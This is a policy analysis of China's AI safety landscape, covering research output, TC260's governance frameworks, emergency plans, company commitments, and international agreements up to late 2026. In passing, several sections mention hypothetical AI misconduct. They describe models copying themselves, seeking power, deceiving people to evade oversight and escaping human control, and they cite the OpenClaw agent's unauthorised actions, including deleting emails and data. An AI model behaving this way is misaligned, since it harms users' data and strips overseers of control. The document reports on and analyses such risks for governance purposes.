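The number of Chinese technical papers on frontier AI safety has grown rapidly. Concordia AI keeps a database of these papers and the groups that write them. In *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), it counted nearly 15 papers a month over the previous six months, a substantial share of them from 11 research groups. Labenz, using Concordia AI's database, puts the figure at 50 to 60 a month by mid-2026. He estimates that the United States and other English-speaking countries produce between 50 and a few hundred a month.

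These figures depend on what Concordia counts as frontier safety and as Chinese, and its criteria may have changed between 2024 and 2026. The figures also aren't compared with total Chinese AI research, so safety's share of it may have risen much less. A minor improvement to a chatbot's refusals counts the same as a study of self-replication. Still, a three- or fourfold increase in about two years is too large to come from a few famous professors signing letters.

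Expert statements are a worse guide to how many experts worry about extreme risks. Wasil and Durgin searched for Chinese statements that acknowledged such risks and did not try to describe the debate about how likely they are. Their collection therefore shows that serious people hold these views, but not what proportion of experts do. Wasil and Durgin describe the Chinese scholars concerned about existential risk as an "influential minority", and Singer and colleagues call the Association's position a minority one in a policy world that remains focused on development.

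The minority who warn of losing control are unusually well connected. Yao has received a public letter of praise from Xi Jinping, Xue advises the State Council, and Huang and Zhou have led two of the country's main state-backed laboratories. They have also addressed many of their warnings to Chinese audiences. By September 2026 China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control as a risk, according to a headline in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. But they have not always changed what their own institutions do. Huang has called for as much investment in dealing with AI's risks as in developing it, yet the Beijing Academy has not become a major producer of safety research.

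Chinese safety researchers also have limited independence. Labenz found no Chinese equivalent of the American non-profits in which a few people can persuade one rich donor to fund an unpopular idea for ten years. Chinese safety researchers mostly work in universities and follow ordinary academic careers. Labenz asked a professor who had published widely on AI safety about *AI 2027*, a well-known American scenario of rapid AI progress. The professor had not read it and called it "too political". Researchers in universities can do a lot of technical work while officials approve of the subject, but they would have few other sources of funding if that approval ended.

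## Have official plans and company practice taken up catastrophic risk?

In July 2024 the Communist Party's Central Committee called for a system of AI safety supervision (人工智能安全监管制度) at its Third Plenum, a meeting that traditionally sets the course of economic reform. The phrase took up less than a line of a very long decision. But Matt Sheehan told the China Media Project that Party talk of AI safety (*anquan*) had previously meant mostly ideology, content and political stability, whereas the decision and some of the official explanations tended to group AI safety with large-scale industrial safety. A month later, in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, Sheehan (2024) judged that safety had become a higher priority for Beijing but was still linked to geopolitical competition and technological progress.

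The Central Committee did not explain how the system would work or who would run it. Officials and standards bodies have since named much larger dangers, in texts that do not by themselves bind AI developers.

| Text | Dangers it names | Threshold or duty | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third Plenum decision, July 2024 | None in particular | A future supervision system | Not specified |
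| AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0, September 2024 | Weapons, cyberattacks, AI seizing control | Registration above an unspecified threshold; advice to developers and users | No one, unless a regulator adopts it |
| National Emergency Response Plan, February 2025 | "Artificial intelligence security" incidents | Monitoring and prevention | Government bodies that handle emergencies |
| Framework 2.0, September 2025 | As in 1.0, plus criminal use of open models | Five risk levels; emergency cut-offs | Regulators of each industry, if they adopt the levels |
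| Emergency guidelines for generative AI, September 2025 | Cyberattacks, tampering, backdoors and others | Four levels of severity; advice to providers | No one, unless a regulator adopts them |
| 15th Five-Year Plan, March 2026 | Data abuse, deepfakes, privacy breaches | Risk management over AI's whole life cycle | Ministries, through their own rules |
| Framework 3.0, September 2026 | Automated cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Principles for grading risks; a scheme for managing agents | No one, unless a regulator adopts it |

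### What changed between the Frameworks

The Framework is China's fullest official account of extreme risks from AI. TC260 has issued a new version every September since 2024.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) lists loss of control last among the ethical risks, after discrimination and challenges to the traditional social order. It warns in surprisingly direct terms that AI might one day acquire outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to take control from humans. A table at the end matches this risk with a much weaker remedy, a paragraph on emergency controls for AI in government departments, critical infrastructure and other key sectors. Such controls would help if the AI running a power grid failed, but not if a model copied itself out of a laboratory before anyone had put it to use.

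TC260 feared that AI would make it much easier for non-experts to design, obtain and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It wanted developers to keep sensitive material on these subjects out of their training data, and wanted better tracing of what customers use AI systems for.

| Subject | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | A future ethical risk, with emergency controls in key sectors | A governing principle, with human control at critical stages and "circuit breakers" for extreme situations |
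| Weapons | Help for non-experts; filter training data and trace end use | Adds that extremists and terrorists could get knowledge from models that retrieve outside documents; keeps the data filter |
| Open models | Encourages open source; warns that flaws in a foundation model can spread to products built on it | Warns that flaws can spread from open models and that criminals can train "malicious models"; asks for better assessment of how flaws spread |

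*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) is the fullest English analysis of version 2.0. It treats the weapons passages as part of a deeper discussion of catastrophic risk. That is fair overall, but version 1.0 already included the filter on training data, so the change on weapons was smaller than the analysis suggests.

The change on loss of control was larger. China Daily (2025) reported that Wang Yingchun of Shanghai AI Laboratory described a "major leap" in the aim, from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that the new version had brought existential risks into policy. Wang's commentary appeared on the CAC's own website, so the regulator evidently had no objection to this reading.

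A circuit breaker is useful only if someone has decided beforehand when to use it, and the phrase "extreme situations" does not specify when. The official English version also uses "loss of control" for the spread of knowledge about weapons, where people lose control of information even though the model may be doing exactly what its user asks. Counting the phrase in Chinese documents would therefore mix up two different dangers.

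Sheehan and Singer regard version 2.0 as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. They find its remedy, assessing how flaws spread, unsatisfying. Such assessments may catch accidental defects, but they would not stop a criminal from removing a model's safeguards. Regulators may hesitate to restrict open models because they see them as protection against American pressure. In version 1.0, TC260 listed foreign export restrictions among the safety risks to AI and recommended open source as part of the answer.

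Version 2.0 also introduced risk grades. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* describes five levels, from low to "extremely serious", which depend on where people use the AI, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. Intelligence is the important addition, because the 2022 algorithm rules grade services mainly by their social reach. A dangerous model with few users could now score highly on at least one factor, though its final grade would depend on how regulators combined all three.

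The third version came out on 14 September 2026. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) lists the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and a CAC data and technology centre among the bodies that helped write it under the CAC's guidance. The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes AI as moving from answering questions to performing tasks, and as already showing signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help make better AI systems and progress speeds up. TC260 called for attention and vigilance over whether this will outrun human foresight and control.

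In 2024 TC260 treated AI's escape from human control as a future problem, but by 2026 it described the process as already under way. Its safety framework still includes preventing loss of control among its principles, and has a separate appendix on agents that runs to about nine pages in Chinese. China Daily mentioned agent risks in its headline, *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). But TC260 still calls promoting innovation its first priority.

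### AI in emergency plans and the Five-Year Plan

In the National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025, the Party and the State Council listed AI security as a subject for "mass monitoring and prevention", along with earthquakes, infectious diseases and network data security. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, take this as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering AI catastrophes, meaning events with at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage. But the list does not show how bad an AI incident officials have in mind, because it also includes network data security, and leaks of network data rarely kill anyone.

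Better evidence of official interest came two months later, when Xi Jinping used a Politburo study session on AI to call for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. TC260 had been drafting guidelines on emergencies since at least December 2024 and issued them in September 2025. They recommend automatic, real-time monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. They follow the four stages of China's emergency law, from prevention to recovery, and sort incidents into ten categories taken from an existing national standard. Those categories were designed for cybersecurity incidents in general, so they fit a hacked chatbot better than a model acting against its developer.

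These arrangements had a small test in early 2026, when OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that carries out tasks on a user's computer, spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments. In February the industry ministry's vulnerability database carried a warning that OpenClaw might take unauthorised actions because of misleading instructions, bad settings or a malicious takeover. In March CNCERT, the national computer emergency team, warned that it could misunderstand its user and delete emails or important production data. Zhang and colleagues also cite reports that central regulators restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies.

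The Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" on the agent OpenClaw, and the subject passed a million views on one social network. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, TC260 then drafted a practice guide covering OpenClaw from installation to removal. Chinese agencies can evidently respond to a faulty agent within weeks. But this fault was visible, and a user who lost emails could uninstall the program. If a more capable model hid what it was doing, users might not notice the fault or be able to remove the model.

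The 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets national priorities for 2026 to 2030, has more authority than any TC260 document but gives less detail about AI's dangers. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) reviews all 30 of the Plan's mentions of AI. The Plan repeats Xi's language on monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and calls for stronger algorithm registration and security assessments. The only specific risks it names in this context are data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches, and it gives much more attention to employment.

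The Plan also calls for "exploring pathways" towards general AI, the technology that scientists warning of catastrophe fear most. Concordia AI reads the wording as cautious and says the Chinese term does not necessarily carry all the connotations of the English "AGI". It also thinks general mechanisms make sense in a five-year document, which is reasonable because a list of risks from early 2026 could look incomplete by 2030. With mechanisms this general, however, a ministry could fulfil this part of the Plan by improving its checks on deepfakes, without ever testing whether a model can help with weapons.

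At the same annual meetings of the legislature and its advisory body, the government's work report mentioned AI governance for the first time, and the National Development and Reform Commission, the main economic planning agency, promised to speed up work on a framework for preventing and controlling AI safety risks. The industry minister told reporters that AI must remain under people's control. Miao Wei, a former industry minister, went further and proposed an emergency system for AI shared by several departments, with regular drills.

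That July, in a speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi called on countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". The quotation comes from MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of Chinese statements compiled by an American institute that campaigns on the dangers of superintelligence. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* identifies this as his first known use of the phrase specifically about AI, but says it is less clear that he meant models with aims of their own.

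Xi distinguished "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险), which DigiChina thinks may show concern about flaws in the design of models. The same two terms are headings in TC260's list of risks, so Xi's speechwriters and the Framework's drafters at least shared a vocabulary. This is a reason to take the Framework seriously, although it isn't binding.

### From the Framework to technical standards

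TC260 has started to turn parts of the Framework into standards. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0, it published the AI Safety Standards System, a draft roadmap of the standards needed to implement the Framework. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) lists the inclusion of frontier risks in such plans among the period's main developments. Ten days after version 2.0 came out, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading AI risks.

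That standard could matter a lot if it included tests of what a model can do. So far, TC260's more detailed work has mostly concerned ordinary use. In January 2026 it published a draft guide to the secure application of AI, whose drafters included two state banks, hospital and school data bodies, Huawei and Alibaba Cloud. The OpenClaw guide followed later that year. Both guides deal with organisations that use AI, although a frontier risk may arise inside the company that builds it.

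In 2025, TC260 dropped its earlier warnings about deception, self-replication and weapons from the standard that AI providers need most. That standard, which companies have to meet in practice, now gives less space to loss of control, while a voluntary text gives it more. The drafters may have thought that a binding test should contain only things a company can measure, although laboratories in several countries were already measuring such capabilities by then.

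The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government think tank, evaluated fifteen coding models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen series in 2025 and rated two as high risk. One of its concerns was how often a non-professional could get complete attack code from the models. It has continued the programme, and ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that companies could register for the first assessments of 2026. Registration is voluntary, so the companies with the most to hide can choose not to take part.

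### What companies promised and what they published

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed AI Safety Commitments organised by the state-backed AI Industry Alliance. They promised to assess models before public release and to keep testing them afterwards, including with red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They also promised to set up ways of managing vulnerabilities and to fix problems in good time.

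These promises are useful, but a company could keep all of them without deciding in advance which capability would make it hold a model back. Deciding this in advance was the central idea of the pledges that companies from several countries, including three Chinese companies, had made in Seoul seven months earlier. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), the pledges were meant to get developers to identify red lines and plan what to do if a model crosses them.

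The China AI Safety and Development Association presented a revised version of the domestic commitments in July 2025. Signatories would strengthen their assessment of AI misuse in "frontier fields" and high-risk situations, which Zhang and colleagues cautiously interpret as a reference to catastrophic misuse. Five companies that had not signed in December joined. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, DeepSeek did not sign the second time. It had reportedly tested its own models for self-replication and hacking ability, though it did not publish the results.

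Concordia AI surveyed thirteen Chinese developers and found that only three had published the results of risk evaluations. Zhang and colleagues reported the figure in a June 2026 paper that does not give the survey's date or define what counted as a result. The figure could therefore describe 2025, and a company that published a few scores on offensive language might have been counted the same as one that published tests of whether its models could help with biological weapons. The figure also does not cover private testing, as DeepSeek's case shows. Even so, outsiders could not check the claims of the other ten developers.

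Full safety policies are rarer still. A frontier safety policy names dangerous capabilities, describes how the developer will test for them, and commits the developer to particular safeguards if a model has them. In December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve developers with such policies, including companies from South Korea, Canada and the United Arab Emirates but none from China. In July 2026, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* named five developers, all American, that had published or updated fuller policies.

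A published policy does not guarantee much. The Future of Life Institute found that the five companies' policies sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to make decisions. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. But outsiders could see this change because Anthropic had published the promise.

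Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of compliance. This probably explains why a company would test content but have no written frontier safety policy, since the regulator asks only for the tests. Some people in the Chinese industry blame American chip controls, and several people told Asia Society that limits on computing power leave less of it for testing. Those limits may explain thin evaluations, but they cannot explain the lack of a written policy, because writing one takes almost no computing power.

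### Yellow lines and red lines

In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the most developed Chinese template for such a policy, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which they hoped developers of general-purpose models would adopt. It is unrelated to TC260's similarly named Framework.

The framework sets two kinds of limit, yellow lines and red lines. A yellow line is an early warning, and a developer whose model comes close to one should add protection and oversight before going further. A red line marks a risk that nobody should accept, and crossing it can lead to restrictions on developing the model further or releasing it. There are thresholds for hacking, biological threats and loss of control. Developers are supposed to predict a model's abilities before training it, test the model before release and keep monitoring it afterwards.

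One of the framework's red lines for biology is crossed when a model lowers the barriers to acquiring and spreading harmful agents. The framework links this red line to tests such as WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biological knowledge. A high score is a good reason for further checks, but it does not show that a model could guide an amateur through laboratory work. Because even a textbook lowers the barriers a little, someone still has to decide how much help is too much. But the laboratory has published results from its own evaluations, which most Chinese developers in Concordia AI's survey had not done.

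Outside testers have filled some of the gap. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* describes a platform, launched by Concordia AI, that tracks models from fifteen leading developers worldwide for hacking, biological risk, chemical risk and loss of control. According to the headline of the platform's August 2026 update, risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. An earlier update, in May, found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. Open weights make this monitoring easier, but the testers can examine a model only after its release, when an open model can no longer be recalled.

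Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, faced that problem in August 2026 with its model GLM-5.3. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company claimed that its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, some in the Linux kernel, and that over 1,000 were critical or high in severity. It presented this as good news for defenders. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) notes that Chinese developers often recommend open models by arguing that security teams can inspect and adapt them. Attackers can adapt them too, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai temporarily held back the weights because of the risk.

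The delay is what a frontier safety policy would require, and it put Zhipu (Z.ai) at a disadvantage, since Chinese laboratories win users through open release. But Zhipu had not published such a policy by the end of 2025, although it had promised one in Seoul. Without a stated threshold, outsiders cannot tell whether Zhipu would also delay the next model, or what had to happen before it released this one. In October, Concordia AI reported that the Kimi models had become harder to use for cyberattacks and that ByteDance had set up a new safety department. Chinese companies seem to be acting on hacking, where the danger is already obvious and their own customers could be victims, but there is much less sign that they are acting on loss of control.

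### Do these texts lead to binding rules or replace them?

Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn its Framework into technical standards and regulation much faster than the United States did with its AI Risk Management Framework, which is also non-binding. Their best example is labelling. In version 1.0, TC260 called for visible and hidden labels on AI-generated content, and a year later companies had to add them. But the 2023 rules on deep synthesis had already required labels, so the Framework recorded a policy already under way, and there is no comparable earlier policy for extreme risks.

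Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* gives a less hopeful reading. After its rules on generative AI, the CAC did not rush to issue more binding rules, and used yearly updates of the Framework to keep its influence. On this view, a new version lets the regulator show that it is keeping up with the technology without imposing costs on companies. The CAC was still willing to regulate other subjects, and later issued binding rules on labels and AI companions. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* points out that legislators also created no new binding duties for developers when they added AI to the Cybersecurity Law in 2025.

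So far, the view that soft texts replace binding rules fits the record on loss of control better than the record on misuse. TC260 dropped its instructions on self-replication from the national standard, and the CAC and its partners removed the phrase "loss of control" from the companion rules. Binding rules on misuse have better prospects because a regulator can add questions about pathogens or malware to an existing test, and police and security agencies already want to stop the people who would ask them. The Asia Society found in August 2026 that proposals about loss of control were unlikely to win support in China, but that cooperation against bad actors in hacking, biology and chemistry might. Xi's July speech and version 3.0 are reasons to doubt that this difference will last, but they have not yet changed what a company must do.

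Two years is also a short time. Chinese officials took about seven years to move from the 2019 principle that AI should be controllable to the 2026 ethics rules, which set out what committees should ask about controllability. With a similar delay, binding rules on the dangers in version 1.0 would arrive around 2031. That would be slow for a technology that TC260 says has begun to improve itself.

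There is a quicker route that does not need a new AI law. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the CAC make filing conditional on a frontier safety policy and on tests for dangerous capabilities. Companies already file their public chatbots, and TC260 already writes the tests they must pass, so the two bodies could do much of this by revising existing documents. The change would not cover models that a company uses only internally. For public models, the legal machinery and tests to copy now exist, and the main obstacle is that officials would have to decide what test score is too dangerous and then refuse a Chinese company permission to launch.

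## Which international AI safety commitments has China accepted?

China signed the Bletchley Declaration, an international statement on the dangers of the most capable AI models, at a summit in Britain in November 2023, ten months before TC260 published its first Safety Framework. According to China Daily, the 28 signatory countries recognised shared concerns about potentially catastrophic risks and committed to cooperating on research, risk assessment and mitigation. They did not agree to test any particular model, report accidents to one another or hold back a dangerous system.

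A government gives up very little by signing a declaration like this. It gives up more by promising to share information or adopt common technical standards, and much more by accepting limits on what its companies may build or letting foreigners monitor them. China's record of accepting such commitments varies with what each text requires and whether China was invited to sign.

| Text | What participants agreed to | China | United States |
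|---|---|---|---|
| Call to action on military AI, The Hague, February 2023 | Use military AI responsibly and keep talking about it | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Recognise frontier risks and cooperate on research | Signed | Signed |
| Bletchley statement on safety testing, November 2023 | Give governments a role in testing advanced models | Not a participant | Joined |
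| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Work towards shared thresholds for severe risks | Did not sign | Signed |
| Blueprint on military AI, Seoul, September 2024 | Keep humans involved in the use of force, including nuclear weapons | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | Keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control | Agreed | Agreed |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | Make AI open, inclusive, ethical and safe | Signed | Refused |
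| Declaration on military AI, A Coruña, February 2026 | Follow a list of principles for military AI | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

### From Bletchley to Paris

Wu Zhaohui, then China's vice-minister of science and technology, told the Bletchley summit that all countries, whatever their size, had equal rights to develop and use AI. By signing the summit's declaration, China also went beyond anything in its binding rules and accepted that frontier models could cause serious harm through deliberate misuse or unintended "issues of control".

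Britain kept part of the second day for countries it considered like-minded. Their governments and several leading AI companies backed an early plan for outside checks on frontier models, which gave governments a role in testing new models before and after release. Neither China nor any Chinese company took part. China's absence does not show that it rejected the plan, because it was not included in the session.

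At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union adopted the main declaration at a leaders' meeting that China did not attend. They also agreed that their AI safety institutes would cooperate more closely. An international network of these institutes began work in San Francisco that November, again without China.

The Seoul Ministerial Statement is a better example of China avoiding a commitment, because the hosts had invited China to the ministers' session. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work towards shared thresholds for severe risks. Their two main examples were a model that helps someone make chemical or biological weapons and a model that evades human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself. China did not sign and does not seem to have explained why. TC260 listed much the same dangers four months later, so China must have considered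 them real. Chinese officials may have disliked joining a process that the United States and its partners had started without them.

Chinese companies went further than their government. Zhipu joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, and 01.AI and MiniMax signed later. The signatories promised to identify red lines and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below a set threshold. This is the strongest limit on development that any Chinese organisation has accepted in an international text, but it is voluntary and each company sets its own thresholds.

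China signed the Paris summit's statement in February 2025, along with about sixty other governments and organisations, while the United States and Britain refused. Vice-President JD Vance warned the summit against excessive regulation. The British government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal enough with national security. China's signature is weak evidence of a commitment to frontier safety, because the signatories merely noted the pledges made at Seoul and the statement is mostly about access, jobs and sustainability.

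The shift from safety to development was not mainly China's doing. In *全球人工智能治理趋势* (*Trends in Global AI Governance*), Yao Xu and colleagues at Fudan University (2026) observe that the Paris summit and the 2026 summit in India both played down safety in favour of development, innovation and investment, and that Britain and the United States renamed their AI safety institutes. They blame Western governments for this, but they also report that development had become the main theme of AI policy everywhere, including in China.

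### Military AI and nuclear weapons

China became more cautious at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started, as the texts became more specific. At the first summit, in The Hague, China endorsed a call to action whose main request was that governments take the subject seriously. It sent a delegation to the second, in Seoul, but did not endorse the Blueprint for Action that about sixty countries supported. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, responded to questions by referring to Xi Jinping's proposals on AI governance and promising that China would stay "open and constructive", without stating any objection to the Blueprint.

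The Blueprint's passage on nuclear weapons may have been one difficulty. The Blueprint called for humans to keep control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use them. Two months later, in Lima, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed more narrowly that humans should keep control over the decision itself. An AI system could therefore analyse radar data and wrongly report an attack without breaching the Lima statement, as long as a person then gave the order to fire.

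The Lima statement is still an important precedent because the two leaders named one specific thing that AI should not do. But it probably required little change from either country, since no public evidence suggests that either planned to let a machine decide on nuclear war. The statement also has no means of verification. This matters because, as Yao Xu and colleagues argue in their discussion of military AI, governments must show that human control is credible and works in practice, not just declare it. They write that in many systems nominally under human control, the person in charge only gives formal approval and has very little room to intervene.

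At the third REAIM summit, in A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final declaration. Neither China nor its main rival, the United States, endorsed it, so the two countries no longer differed on this point.

Governments have also discussed lethal autonomous weapons under a United Nations weapons convention since 2014. Yao Xu and colleagues attribute the lack of a binding result largely to the consensus rule, which lets a few countries block an agreement. China has supported a ban in principle, but in a 2018 position paper it defined the weapons very narrowly. The definition covers only weapons that are lethal, act without human intervention throughout, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately and can learn beyond what humans expected. It therefore excludes any weapon with a working off switch, a feature nearly all armies would want.

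### China's own proposals

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* highlights two of its principles, respect for national sovereignty and the development of AI as a global public good under the United Nations. The Initiative also calls for AI to remain under human control at all times and for a testing system based on risk levels, but Xi set no tests or deadlines. He was more pointed about access to technology, opposing exclusive groups and technological monopolies that stop other countries from developing AI.

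China then raised access to AI at the United Nations. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries build AI capacity, which the United States supported. China had backed an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI in March that year. Both resolutions are general and non-binding.

A year later, Premier Li Qiang told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI "should be under human control" however the technology evolved (Pandaily, *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025*). The conference also issued the *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Xinhua, 2025), whose preamble describes AI as a possible public good that brings unprecedented opportunities and risks. Its safety section calls for timely risk assessment, grading by risk, a testing system, and cooperation on sharing information about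 threats and responding to emergencies. Sharing threat information is the most useful of China's proposals for frontier safety, since a warning about a dangerous model would help other governments even if they disagreed about everything else. But China did not promise to issue such warnings, and the Plan doesn't define what would count as a threat.

Li also proposed a new international body, which was set up much faster than most. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to create the World AI Cooperation Organization. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. The signatories included Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa, and another eight countries joined soon afterwards, according to SESEC. On 9 November, a foreign ministry spokesman put the number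 of founding members at 38, Xinhua reported.

At the conference the next day, Xi asked countries to prevent loss of control of AI. In the version carried by BRICS Africa Channel's *2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference*, he also said that AI development should be a symphony of international cooperation and not a solo performance by one country. The new organisation is much better suited to promoting cooperation than to preventing loss of control, because China is its only member with several companies near the frontier of AI and the United States does not belong to it.

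### What members of the new organisation must do

The legislature's Standing Committee ratified the agreement on 6 November in a one-sentence decision. Ratification makes it China's most formal international commitment on AI so far, but does not show how much the agreement requires of China. The fullest legal commentary is by Magliveras (2026), a Greek professor of international law, who goes through the agreement's main articles.

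He lists four purposes from Article 2, including widening access to AI and closing the gap between rich and poor countries. The last is safety. Members are to address AI's risks collectively and promote "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy AI". Article 3 limits the organisation to civilian AI, which excludes autonomous weapons and the use of AI in nuclear command. The organisation's functions include matching countries that need AI services with those that can supply them, coordinating rules and technical standards, and supporting open-source development.

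In Magliveras's account, members' only specific duty is to pay an annual contribution to the budget. He describes no duty to test models, report incidents, admit inspectors or restrict development. A country that wants to leave must give at least a year's notice and pay what it owes. China could therefore meet these obligations without changing how its companies build AI.

The organisation could still create duties later. Its Council, in which every member has a seat, decides by consensus or, if every effort at consensus fails, by two-thirds of those present and voting, with at least two-thirds of the members present. If all 38 countries ratified the agreement and only the minimum of 26 voted, 18 votes would be enough, so China would have no veto. Magliveras suggests that the organisation might adopt legally binding principles without a new treaty. This looks optimistic, because the power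 to coordinate rules does not obviously include the power to impose them, and many members joined to get technology rather than regulation.

The agreement enters into force after three ratifications. China was the first to ratify, so at least two more countries still had to do so. Magliveras worries that, with only three members, one country could in theory decide alone, because two members would make a quorum and one of them could abstain. The problem would disappear as more countries joined.

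Funding may also influence the organisation's work. Companies, individuals, governments and international bodies can contribute if the Council approves and the contribution does not distort the organisation's purposes. An AI developer could therefore help fund the body that coordinates technical standards for its products. Many international organisations accept such money, but a safety regulator would normally need stricter rules.

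After China's ratification, the foreign ministry's Guo Jiakun said that the organisation would concentrate on practical cooperation and capacity building for developing countries. In Xinhua's report, he also spoke of sharing AI's opportunities and benefits and of fair global governance, but did not mention preventing catastrophes. SESEC likewise puts capacity building first among the three priorities it lists, and considers it an open question whether members will adopt Chinese-led standards. The organisation is a development body with safety among its aims. It is worth having, but it does not oblige members to make any model safer.

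### The 2026 talks with the United States

The most important talks for frontier AI are between the United States and China, which have the most capable models. Concordia AI reported the launch of an AI dialogue between them on 22 May 2026, after Trump and Xi met that month, and found Chinese experts "cautiously optimistic".

The first round of the dialogue took place in September. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York a few days before Xi's visit to Washington, and China's commerce ministry then announced that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI. It was the first of a new series, since Biden administration officials had already discussed AI with a Chinese delegation in Geneva in May 2024.

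*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports the most specific proposal, which Bessent said came from the United States: a mechanism for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. This might stop one government from mistaking an AI agent's cyberattack for a deliberate act by the other. But the two sides would have to agree on what counts as an incident and how soon to report it. If the mechanism covered only national security, it might also leave out a model that had escaped from a private laboratory but not yet done any damage.

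Xi told reporters at the White House on 24 September that China and the United States had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". Trump had written on social media that morning that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and that China's position was the same. Two days earlier, Trump had told the United Nations that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) took Xi's remark as a sign of some openness to setting boundaries, but Xi did not name any.

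The summit ended the next day without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). The White House announced a dialogue channel on AI's risks and benefits, with a follow-up exchange in November. It also said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). The incident line was still at the planning stage.

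Both governments had reasons to keep their commitments small. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both sides wanted to avoid a catastrophe but had also declared AI valuable for global competition, which made cooperation hard. Roytburg lists looser American export controls on advanced chips among Xi's main requests for the visit. At the Security Council that week, Pakistan, a founding member of China's new organisation, warned against safety measures that became "instruments of denial of technology".

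The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Xi repeated his call for human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). It is unclear whether officials also held the separate November round that the White House had announced. As of 19 November, Trump was the one publicly rejecting global rules, although his own treasury secretary had made the only specific proposal.

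### Which kinds of commitment China has accepted

The table sorts the record by type of commitment. A blank in the "avoided" column does not mean China would agree if asked.

| Kind | Accepted | Avoided | Never offered, or held up by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Bletchley, Paris, the first military text, the Lima nuclear statement | Seoul Ministerial Statement, the later military texts | Main Seoul declaration; Trump rejects global rules |
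| Information sharing | Dialogue with the United States, scientific reports, United Nations talks | | Network of safety institutes; incident line not yet agreed |
| Technical standards | A general aim of coordination in the new organisation | Work on shared risk thresholds at Seoul | Joint testing by Western institutes |
| Verification | None | | No government has put a specific scheme to China |
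| Limits on development | None by the state; voluntary pledges by three companies | | No government has put a specific limit to China |

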